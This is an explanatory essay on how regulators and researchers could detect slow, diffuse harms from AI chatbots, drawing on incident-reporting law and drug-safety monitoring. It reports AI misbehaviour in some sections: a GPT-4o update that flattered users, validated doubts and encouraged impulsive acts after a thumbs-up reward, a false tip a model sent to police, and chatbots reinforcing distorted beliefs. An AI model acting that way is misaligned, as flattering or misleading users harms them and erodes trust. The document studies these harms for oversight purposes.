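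Deadlines raise a related problem. Hoefer gives the example of a false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would have started in September. The increase in loneliness from the chatbot didn't happen on a particular date, so the deadline can only run from discovery. If the company never surveys its users, it may never discover the increase, and the 15-day deadline would then never start.

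### What reformers propose

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the breach has led even OpenAI to ask California for a stronger law. Most of the detailed proposals come from researchers.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance institute, recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
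- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it;
- specify which data developers must keep;
- try out *safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- check that developers fix what failed and share the lessons.

Several of these resemble what NASA and the FAA do, and the last one addresses Macrae's criticism. They would have led to a report of the Hugging Face breach, but not of the chatbot, because even a near miss is an event and the chatbot's harm had no single event to report. The rule on keeping data might help indirectly, if it covered the usage records and surveys that a later investigator would need.

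Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for choosing which models to regulate partly by the computing power used to train them. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, since a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot see how people then use it. These changes might cover a small company with a companion chatbot, which SB 53 does not.

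They also note that no standards exist for AI incidents, and that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reporting less burdensome and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. For example, an analyst whose bonus depends on a chatbot's growth has a reason not to report loneliness among its users.

Arnold and Llerena's suggestion that companies report at regular intervals, and be allowed to anonymise and combine their reports, comes closest to addressing slow harm. They suggest this mainly to reduce the burden on companies, but periodic reports would also help with the chatbot, because they fall due whether or not anything has happened. California already requires something similar for a different risk. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally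 every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Safe harbours need more care with slow harm than with near misses. Hoefer observes that a candid report shows investigators what engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff also wants to know. In November an unnamed official said that the federal task force had urged agencies to limit penalties for at least a year, because fear of penalties discouraged companies from sharing information about cybersecurity incidents (金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026)). A month earlier, the same task force had threatened companies that failed to report.

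The FAA's waiver covers a mistake that is already over, but the chatbot would keep making people lonelier after its operator filed the report. If the report protected the operator from then on, the operator could disclose the harm, change nothing and keep the revenue. A sensible safe harbour would protect the disclosure but not a later decision to leave the product unchanged. Facebook made a similar decision in 2020 when it refused to extend its ranking fix.

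### A form for slow harm

A report of slow harm would have to describe a change in a group of people. None of the current rules provides a form for such a report, but the earlier sections suggest what questions the form should include. The right-hand column shows how the chatbot company might fill it in.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What got worse, and for whom? | Loneliness among adult users |
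| How did you measure it? | The same questionnaire, a year apart, for 17,400 users and 17,400 similar non-users |
| How large is the change? | Users' average rose by 0.03 SD more than non-users' (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.05) |
| How many people are exposed? | 10 million |
| What changed in the product? | Since March, the chatbot starts conversations by itself |
| What else could explain it? | People who were already becoming lonelier may have been more likely to sign up |
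| Which measurements have you stopped or altered? | A survey of teenage users ended in June |
| Who will investigate, and by when? | An outside team, within six months |

A company could file this *trend report*, which describes a signal in the first section's sense, without admitting that it had caused anything. The question about stopped measurements matters because of disputes like the one over Project Mercury. If Meta had been required to report in 2020 that it had ended the study and why, a regulator could have looked at the data then.

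Companies would also file *aggregate reports*, which are regular totals of complaints, crisis referrals and similar events. These totals are of little use without the number of users. If complaints about a chatbot rise from 200 to 300 a year while its users increase from 5 million to 10 million, the rate has fallen from 40 per million to 30. Companies should also report any change in how they collect or count these events, because moving the complaint button can affect the total more than changes in people's lives do.

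Both kinds of report still come from the company. NASA hears from mechanics and controllers as well as pilots, and the equivalent for a chatbot would include people who don't use it. A husband may notice that his wife no longer rings her friends, or a teacher may notice that pupils have stopped asking each other for help. They may see a change that the user cannot, but the company's complaint form is unlikely to reach them. A public form should therefore ask people what has changed around them, without assuming that they have an account or can name the product responsible.

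Such accounts are weak evidence of cause, but they are useful for suggesting what to measure. Similarly, Rowe and colleagues found complaints on Reddit that revealed kinds of harm experts had not listed.

Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only what their own risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer or worse ones. A duty to file trend reports would create the same incentive unless companies also had to take certain measurements. A later section covers who could impose that requirement and which measurements it could include.

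### Would lower thresholds bury investigators?

People usually object that lower thresholds produce more reports than anyone can read. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. Uber's test programme illustrates the risk, because it had a backlog of unreviewed near misses.

The objection is partly right for single events. Arnold and Llerena would match the reporting threshold to the effort required. A short notice can cover many kinds of event, while the narrow legal definitions still apply to cases that need a full investigation. They would also set urgent deadlines only for the worst events. This works if the people reading the short notices can recognise the important ones.

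Incident reports could not reveal the chatbot's harm. Suppose its operator has to pass on reports of severe loneliness, and one in 100 users past the threshold makes one. The regulator would receive about 2,440 reports a year, of which about 2,275 would have arrived even if the chatbot were harmless. An investigator who spent an hour on each would need more than a year to get through them and would not find one that was clearly the chatbot's fault. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the more serious reports would be just as ambiguous.

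Counting the reports works better. The chatbot adds about 167 reports, while a total of 2,275 typically varies by about 48 (its square root) from year to year through chance alone. The increase would therefore stand out if the regulator knew what total to expect. With a tenth as many reports, the chatbot would add about 17 and chance variation would be about 15, so the increase would not stand out. More reports mean more work for anyone reading them one at a time, but they make a small change in the total easier to see.

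The total also depends on how readily people complain. The chatbot raises it by about 7%, and a newspaper article that made lonely users 7% more likely to report would raise it by the same amount. A survey of a random sample avoids this problem because the researchers choose whom to ask, but it can cover only outcomes somebody has already thought of. Drug regulators have the same problem with side-effect reports, and have spent decades working out which increases deserve an investigation.

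## How does medicine find side effects that its trials missed?

Drug companies must test a new drug on people before selling it, but trials are too small and too short to find every side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of producing no cases. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

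Liver failure is rare enough that a doctor who sees a case will probably suspect the patient's new drug. A drug that makes heart attacks slightly more common is much harder to detect, because many people have heart attacks anyway. The feed and the companion chatbot pose a similar problem.

### Three layers of monitoring

The oldest method is *spontaneous reporting*, in which doctors, patients and companies tell a regulator about suspected side effects. Britain has the Yellow Card scheme, and the World Health Organization collects reports internationally in VigiBase. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to receive about 6 million reports a year through seven databases, which also covered products such as vaccines, medical devices and cosmetics. In 2026 it began merging them into one, according to an FDA press release.

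In *active monitoring*, the regulator searches health records that hospitals and insurers keep for their own purposes, without waiting for anyone to suspect a problem. The main American system is Sentinel. The last layer is studies that a regulator orders a company to carry out after approval.

Under US law, the FDA can order a company to study a drug's side effects only if it finds that reports and Sentinel will not answer the question, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). It can order a clinical trial, which costs more, only if such a study will not answer it either. By the end of 2024, the FDA had judged Sentinel good enough to examine 26 serious risks of 11 drugs without ordering a company study.

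Regulators can also use one layer to investigate a concern raised in another. The FDA found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while taking nadolol, one of the heart drugs called beta-blockers. It then used Sentinel to see how many children took beta-blockers and how often this happened to them. Together with other reports and data from poison centres, the results led to a new warning for all beta-blockers.

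### Comparing reports with other reports

A regulator with 30 reports of a side effect usually doesn't know how many people took the drug, or how many had the same trouble and said nothing. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) avoids the problem by comparing reports with other reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

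Here a is the number of reports that link the product to the harm, and b is the number of other reports about that product. c and d are the same counts for all other products combined. Britain's regulator uses this measure on its Yellow Card reports, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*.

Suppose a regulator collected complaints about chatbots in the same way, and 30 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot described dependence, compared with 50 of 10,000 reports about all the others. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 6.

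*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* lists the usual conditions for calling such a result a signal: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how poorly chance explains the difference) of at least 4, and a 95% confidence interval above 1. The chatbot's result easily meets them, with a chi-squared of about 79 and an interval from 3.8 to 9.4.

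But the ratio is calculated from complaints, which can change for reasons unrelated to dependence. If 500 of the chatbot's 1,000 reports concerned a billing fault and the company fixed it, the next year's figures might be 30 in 500. The ratio would then double to 12 without anyone becoming more dependent.

A worse problem arises when every product does the same harm. If 30 in 1,000 reports about one chatbot describe dependence, and so do 300 in 10,000 reports about other chatbots, the ratio of the two shares is 1. It would still be 1 if both shares doubled. This is usually a smaller problem for drug regulators, because a painkiller and an antibiotic have different side effects, so each provides a baseline for the other. Chatbots are much more alike, and many run on the same few underlying models. A regulator could compare them with video games or word processors instead, but people complain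 about those for other reasons.

### Vioxx

Vioxx (the brand name of rofecoxib) was a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis. More than 80 million people took it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before approval | A Merck study finds nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack at a low dose |
| 20 May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx with a label that does not mention heart attacks |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives VIGOR, a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller |
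| April 2002 | Information about the risk goes on the label |
| August 2004 | A study by FDA and Kaiser Permanente researchers finds 3.7 times the risk at a high dose and 1.5 times at a low dose, compared with a rival drug |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx after another trial, APPROVe, finds more heart attacks and strokes than with a placebo |

The best-known estimate of the harm from Vioxx comes from *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. Graham, the FDA scientist behind the August study, told the US Senate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30–40% of the victims had probably died. He estimated the number of cases by applying the risks in Merck's own trials to the whole country. His study had put the number at nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative.

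Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events from Vioxx. They appear to have multiplied the excess in the APPROVe trial, 16 per 1,000 patients, by all 80 million users. The result is probably much too high, since the trial's patients took Vioxx for a long time and many users didn't. In their own British data, people who had taken it for less than three months had no clear increase in risk.

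Very few of these heart attacks reached the regulators as suspected side effects while Vioxx was on sale. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues searched VigiBase for *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018) and found that the first report of an acute heart attack dated from the last quarter of 2003. The reports crossed the usual statistical threshold only a year later, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Of 2,422 reports, 93% described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it. The statistic peaked in 2008, almost four years after the withdrawal.

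Doctors had little reason to report the heart attacks earlier. A heart attack in a 74-year-old with arthritis has many possible causes, and rheumatic disease itself raises the risk. Publicity, and perhaps lawyers, later gave people a reason to reconsider past cases.

The gap may have been slightly narrower than it looks. Patadia and colleagues list only narrow search terms, such as "acute" and "silent" myocardial infarction, so they may have missed reports that said only "myocardial infarction". The FDA was also already writing reviews of reported possible heart problems in February 2001, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

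A lack of data was only part of the failure. VIGOR had shown the danger in 2000, but Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and Vioxx was harmless. Naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to explain the whole difference between the two drugs. Graham testified that the 2002 label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He also said that the office that had approved Vioxx was responsible for acting against it, and wanted to be 95% certain of harm before doing so. Graham was in open conflict with his managers. Even so, by 2002 the main problem seems to have been that people had measured the harm, explained it away and not acted on it.

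### What health records add

Hospitals record heart attacks whether or not anyone blames a drug for them. If pharmacy records show who was taking Vioxx at the time, an analyst can compare the rate of heart attacks among people taking the drug with the rate among people who weren't.

Patadia and colleagues looked back through European health databases covering 30 million people to see when the heart risk of Vioxx, an arthritis drug, could have been detected. A signal appeared in the third quarter of 2000, when people on Vioxx had 4.5 times the heart attack rate of people who were not taking it. The ratio later settled at around 2. The method didn't correct for other differences between the groups, and people who need a strong arthritis drug are older and sicker than most. Monitoring at the time would have had to wait six months to a year for the data, but the signal would still have come about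 three years before the drug was withdrawn.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared patients with themselves, which reduced the problem of comparing different people. They took 3,210 British patients who had used Vioxx at some point and had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared the three months before each patient's event with up to four earlier three-month periods. Patients were on Vioxx in 42% of the periods just before the event and in 29% of the earlier ones. This *case-crossover* design detected a significant effect with two years of data, while a comparison with similar patients who had not had an event needed three.

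Fixed traits such as sex or family history can't distort the case-crossover result, since they stay the same for each person throughout, but growing use of the drug can. As a drug spreads, people are more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, whether or not they have a heart attack. The researchers adjusted only for age, so some of the early signal may come from Vioxx's growing popularity.

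The FDA set up Sentinel after a 2007 law required it to build an active system for detecting side effects. According to the Sentinel Initiative, the system covered 541.5 million patient identifiers by October 2025, and new data were still arriving for about 139 million people. People who change insurer can have more than one identifier. Each insurer converts its data to a common format and keeps them, so no central file holds all the records. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's staff send every insurer the same program, and the insurers run it on their own computers and return only summary results.

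Of Sentinel's 86 studies between 2022 and 2024, 17 helped the FDA conclude that no action was needed. The rest contributed to outcomes such as four label changes and one withdrawal, or to other work. Sentinel can also search for unsuspected harms. When analysts tried this on semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, the software raised alerts for nausea, a known side effect, and for obesity, a reason people take the drug. A similar search on a companion chatbot might well raise an alert for loneliness because some people were already lonely when they started using it.

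### An alarm that adds up small rises

Monitoring goes on month after month, so somebody has to decide when a rise is large enough to act on. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is an alarm that engineers first used in factories to detect a gradual fault:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

In each month t, x_t is how far the measurement is above its usual level, in units of its ordinary month-to-month variation. The allowance, k, is a rise too small to worry about. Each month, the alarm adds x_t − k to a running total, S, and it goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of good months can't build up a negative total that would hide a later harm.

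Suppose a survey measures loneliness among a chatbot's users every month, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Month | x | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 4.7 (alarm) |

No single month is unusual. An analyst who waited for one at least 2 units above normal would have seen nothing in all nine.

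A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. If each month's ordinary variation follows a normal distribution and doesn't depend on the month before, the averages with k = 0.5 are roughly these:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay after a lasting rise of 1 unit | Delay after a lasting rise of 0.5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months | 17 months |
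| 4 | 28 years | 8 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10 months | 38 months |

The right choice depends on how much harm a month of delay causes. By Graham's higher estimates, Vioxx caused an average of 1,400 to 2,200 extra cases for each month it was on the US market.

Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, ran a CUSUM on past heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals. They used 1997 and 1998 as the baseline and set the threshold to allow one false alarm every 50 months. The alarm first sounded in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale. From November 2000, the CUSUM total stayed above the threshold for 48 months, until October 2004, the month after Vioxx was withdrawn.

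Admissions for heart attacks were 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on sale, a suspiciously large rise. Nearly a million Americans a year go to hospital with a heart attack, and even Graham's upper figure comes to about 26,000 extra cases a year, or less than 3%. Unless Vioxx was several times as popular in Boston as elsewhere, something else must have added to the rise. Brownstein and colleagues found that admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and one other condition did not follow the same pattern, which makes a general change at the hospitals less likely, but a change specific to heart attacks, such as a more sensitive test, could still have contributed. A CUSUM by itself can't identify the cause of a rise, but the fall in admissions after the withdrawal suggests that Vioxx contributed.

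Tracking more numbers also leads to more false alarms. With the Boston threshold, a hospital that tracked 100 separate diagnoses would get about two a month.

### Why social data set it off too often

The thresholds in the table are based on the assumption that each month's measurement is independent of the others. Social measurements rarely are. A recession or a bad winter lasts for months, so one gloomy month usually follows another.

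Correlation between months can make false alarms much more common. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, any eight months whose x values add up to more than 8 will set off the alarm. When nothing is wrong, the chance that a given eight months will do this is 0.23% if the months are independent. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, and halves with each further month, the chance is 3.7%, about 16 times as high. False alarms expected once in a generation would instead come every few years, and people would probably learn to ignore them.

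Analysts can correct for this by predicting each month from the one before and using only the prediction error in the alarm. But a lasting harm soon becomes part of the prediction. In this example, a rise of 1 unit shrinks to an error of about 0.58 units, and the average delay at h = 4 grows from about 8 months to about 20. Analysts can instead keep the original data and raise h until the alarm would not have gone off during past recessions, but this also delays detection and requires many years of data from before the product existed.

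### How much of this transfers to AI?

Spontaneous reporting is the easiest of medicine's methods to copy. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on delusions that chatbots appear to reinforce, suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme to collect reports of mental health harms related to AI. That could work for delusions, which families and doctors notice, but it would fail to reveal a slight rise in loneliness, in the same way that reports about Vioxx failed to reveal the drug's harm.

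Active monitoring is harder to copy, partly because it relies on the product staying the same, as drugs do and AI systems mostly don't. Vioxx was the same substance in 2004 as in 1999, and its signal still took two years to appear in the British case-crossover analysis. A company may replace a chatbot's model several times in two years. Analysts could pool the versions, but if only one did harm, the harmless ones would dilute its effect. Companies would at least have to keep a dated record of which version each user had, as drug makers do with batch numbers.

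Medicine also has a record of the prescribed dose, since a prescription gives the milligrams and the number of tablets. Minutes of chatbot use are less informative, because the company counts an hour about spreadsheet formulas the same as an hour about grief.

Sentinel also works because an insurer pays for both the tablets and the hospital stay, so exposure and outcome are in the same person's record. With a chatbot, the company knows who used it and an insurer knows who became ill, but nobody can match the two. Sentinel leaves the data with each insurer and combines the totals, which doesn't solve this because each insurer must already hold both exposure and outcome. Somebody would have to link individual chat accounts to medical records, which would create a very sensitive file. Even then, the records would miss most loneliness, because most lonely people never see a doctor about it.

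Finally, researchers could compare Vioxx users with the many people who took something else. Few people remain who don't use AI, as with the feed. Comparing the same people at different times would help in some cases, but Moslemzadeh and colleagues note that this design suits sudden events and brief exposures. It might show whether a late-night session raises the risk of a crisis the next day, but it would be poor at detecting dependence that grows over a year of daily use.

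Medicine has not yet applied its monitoring methods to most of its own AI. Only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring them after release, according to research cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026).

### The Watchtower proposal

Williams and Scurrell propose adapting drug monitoring to AI. They argue that developers test their systems with a typical adult in mind, although many users are children or old people. Under their proposal, independent evaluators would simulate users of different ages, ask specialists such as child psychologists to look for failures, and monitor systems continuously after release. The monitoring would have a separate baseline for each of six life stages, from early childhood to 65 and over.

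Separate baselines can reveal changes that barely move the overall average. Suppose teenagers make up 5% of a chatbot's users, and their average session lengthens from 30 minutes to 45 while everyone else's stays at 30. The teenagers' average rises by 50%, but the overall average rises by only 45 seconds, which a company could easily overlook. Williams and Scurrell also suggest that a jump in session length could show healthy interest in adults but dependence in adolescents.

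| Obstacle | Does the proposal answer it? |
|---|---|
| An average hides harm to one age group | Yes, if the company knows its users' ages |
| Models change often | Partly: monitoring continues after each change, but may not show which version did harm |
| The company judges its own product | Yes, if evaluators stay financially independent |
| No recorded dose | Partly: it suggests measures such as session length and how hard users find it to stop |
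| No link to health outcomes | No |
| Few people without exposure | No: a baseline for teenagers is still a baseline of teenagers who use AI |

The rule for raising an alarm also needs work. Williams and Scurrell would pass findings to regulators according to severity, so that one grave incident counts for more than a large number of mild ones. This suits a case like a chatbot giving a child dangerous instructions, but it would hold back the many mild incidents that a diffuse harm produces. Elsewhere in the paper they ask regulators to add up low-severity signals, which is much closer to a CUSUM. They don't say which rule to follow when the two conflict.

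More baselines also mean more false alarms. Six age groups with ten measurements each need 60 charts. If the threshold is set so that a single chart gives one false alarm in 28 years, the 60 charts together would give one about every five and a half months, or more often if the data are correlated. Investigators could manage that number if they quickly checked each alarm against a second set of data.

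Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that it is still hard to separate the effects of AI from those of schools, the economy and other influences, and that nobody has fully validated their measures. They also point out that age is easy to confuse with generation. If 20-year-olds in 2030 check a chatbot's answers less often than 20-year-olds did in 2026, a baseline for that age would show the decline, but not whether it came from using the chatbot or from growing up with different technology and schooling.

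## What can the records of chatbot conversations show?

A chatbot provider has the text of every conversation, while the company behind a content feed has little more than clicks. Users may mention that they are lonely or have stopped seeing friends, and the text also includes the chatbot's replies. Just as drug regulators can search health records, analysts can search these conversations for signs of harm without waiting for anyone to report it. But the conversations can be more intimate than a medical file, and there are far too many for people to read.

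### Counting conversations without reading them

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described one answer in *Clio* (2024). In its system, also called Clio, language models read the conversations and employees see only descriptions of large groups of them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such descriptions, explains the main steps:

1. **Summarise.** A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, such as "asks how to word a message to a former partner". Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
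2. **Group.** Software puts summaries with similar meanings together.
3. **Remove.** The system discards groups that contain few users or few conversations (fewer than 50, for example). A model describes each remaining group, and another grades the description for privacy, from 1 if it contains details such as names to 5 if it is entirely general.
4. **Count.** Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group.

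Because the groups come from the conversations and not from a list of expected harms, they can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. However, Clio's developers acknowledged that identifying details might get past several safeguards at once, and that a description could expose something sensitive about a community without naming any of its members.

The minimum group size also hides rare patterns. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, a group of 50 is one conversation in 30,000. A new kind of harm rarer than that would not appear in the results until analysts took a larger sample.

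### An update that users liked

Conversation records do not help a company that checks them for the wrong things. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

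OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model more flattering. The company trains a model by rewarding responses that score well on several signals. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

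| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Generally good, but none of them tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | Mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Experts trying out the model | Some said that it felt slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had staff researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of its launch process. When good numbers conflicted with a few experts' unease, managers went with the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

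By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for flattery before each launch, and to block launches over problems with the model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' judgments and announce even subtle updates.

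OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly because the change was sudden and easy to see. If the same change had arrived in 50 small updates over two years, testers who compared each version only with the one before might not have noticed a problem. A model that made its users slightly lonelier might also sound the same as before.

### How a tiny rate becomes a large number

Six months later OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, a number that ChatGPT had passed according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

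| What the conversations contain | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

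Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. We also can't tell from a weekly rate how many people are affected in a year. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million.

None of these figures shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. People planned suicide before chatbots existed, and some people who plan it today tell a chatbot. Suppose 0.10% of similar people who don't use ChatGPT plan suicide in a given week. The rate among ChatGPT users would then be 0.05 percentage points higher, a difference of 400,000 people, and investigators would have good reason to ask whether ChatGPT was responsible. If the rate among non-users were 0.20%, ChatGPT might be helping, or many of its users might be keeping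 their plans to themselves. OpenAI cannot calculate the rate for non-users in the same way because non-users have no ChatGPT conversations to analyse.

Errors also matter more when an analyst is looking for something rare. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier (software that sorts conversations into categories) catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. For every million users, it flags 630 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the company reports a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%. If a new version wrongly flags 1.5 in 1,000, the reported rate rises to 0.21% even though the users have not changed.

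OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change materially. Its classifiers have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating how serious harmful content was. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says this was the usual reason ChatGPT failed to block such content.

OpenAI also reported that an update cut the share of replies breaking its guidelines on these subjects by 65–80%. This measure is useful because a company controls its model's replies far more directly than its users' mental health. But the guidelines are OpenAI's own, and the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. The figure also doesn't show whether anybody became less distressed.

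### When a chatbot does the thinking

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a less obvious harm, which they call *situational disempowerment*. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. For example, a chatbot that tells a user "you're right about the government plot" has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

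The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. The researchers then used Clio's method of summarising and grouping conversations to find what the worrying ones had in common.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. In 0.048% of conversations, the text suggested that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of such a belief. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential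 of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The 0.076% figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users per week based on their condition, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations based largely on what the chatbot might do to the user's beliefs.

The ratings are rough. More than 95% came within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale a random guess would do so 50–75% of the time, depending on the human's rating. The first filter also removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

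They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. This is a signal in the earlier sense, but its cause is unknown. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

Even improving the model could produce such a rise, as fixing a billing fault did in the earlier example of complaints about chatbots. If the model makes fewer mistakes, fewer users may leave ratings to complain about them, and disempowering conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

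Users gave conversations with disempowering potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings could plausibly have favoured such conversations. However, users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave a thumbs-up less often than average, and many of them expressed regret. Users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they did not know the belief was false.

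### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

Unlike transcripts, a trial can test what caused a change. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

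Their first version, from March 2025, reported several differences between these groups. For example, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. But the voices also affected how much time people spent, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a false difference or hide a real one. The abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

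The remaining evidence was a correlation between choosing to use the chatbot more and ending up worse off. The first version had found that people who used it more were lonelier and socialised less, even after adjusting for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But a bad month could explain both the extra chatting and the loneliness. The trial also could not show whether using a chatbot was worse than not using one, because every participant used one.

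Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, made that comparison more directly. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. People in the conversation group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample was 12,365 people and that the conversation group found the conversations pleasant, so a provider that relied on ratings would have thought these users were doing well.

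This trial is much larger than OpenAI's, but by the formula for product tests, two groups of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more. Adjusting for earlier answers would lower that limit to about 0.036 SD if they had a correlation of 0.7 with later ones. A shift of 0.03 SD, like the one in the companion chatbot example, could still go unnoticed.

The task itself may also partly explain the French result. Thinking about personal problems every day could make people feel worse whether or not a chatbot replies, and Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations might prolong rumination. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a smaller trial that partly checks this. In it, 296 new students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal.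 Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But with about 99 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 SD.

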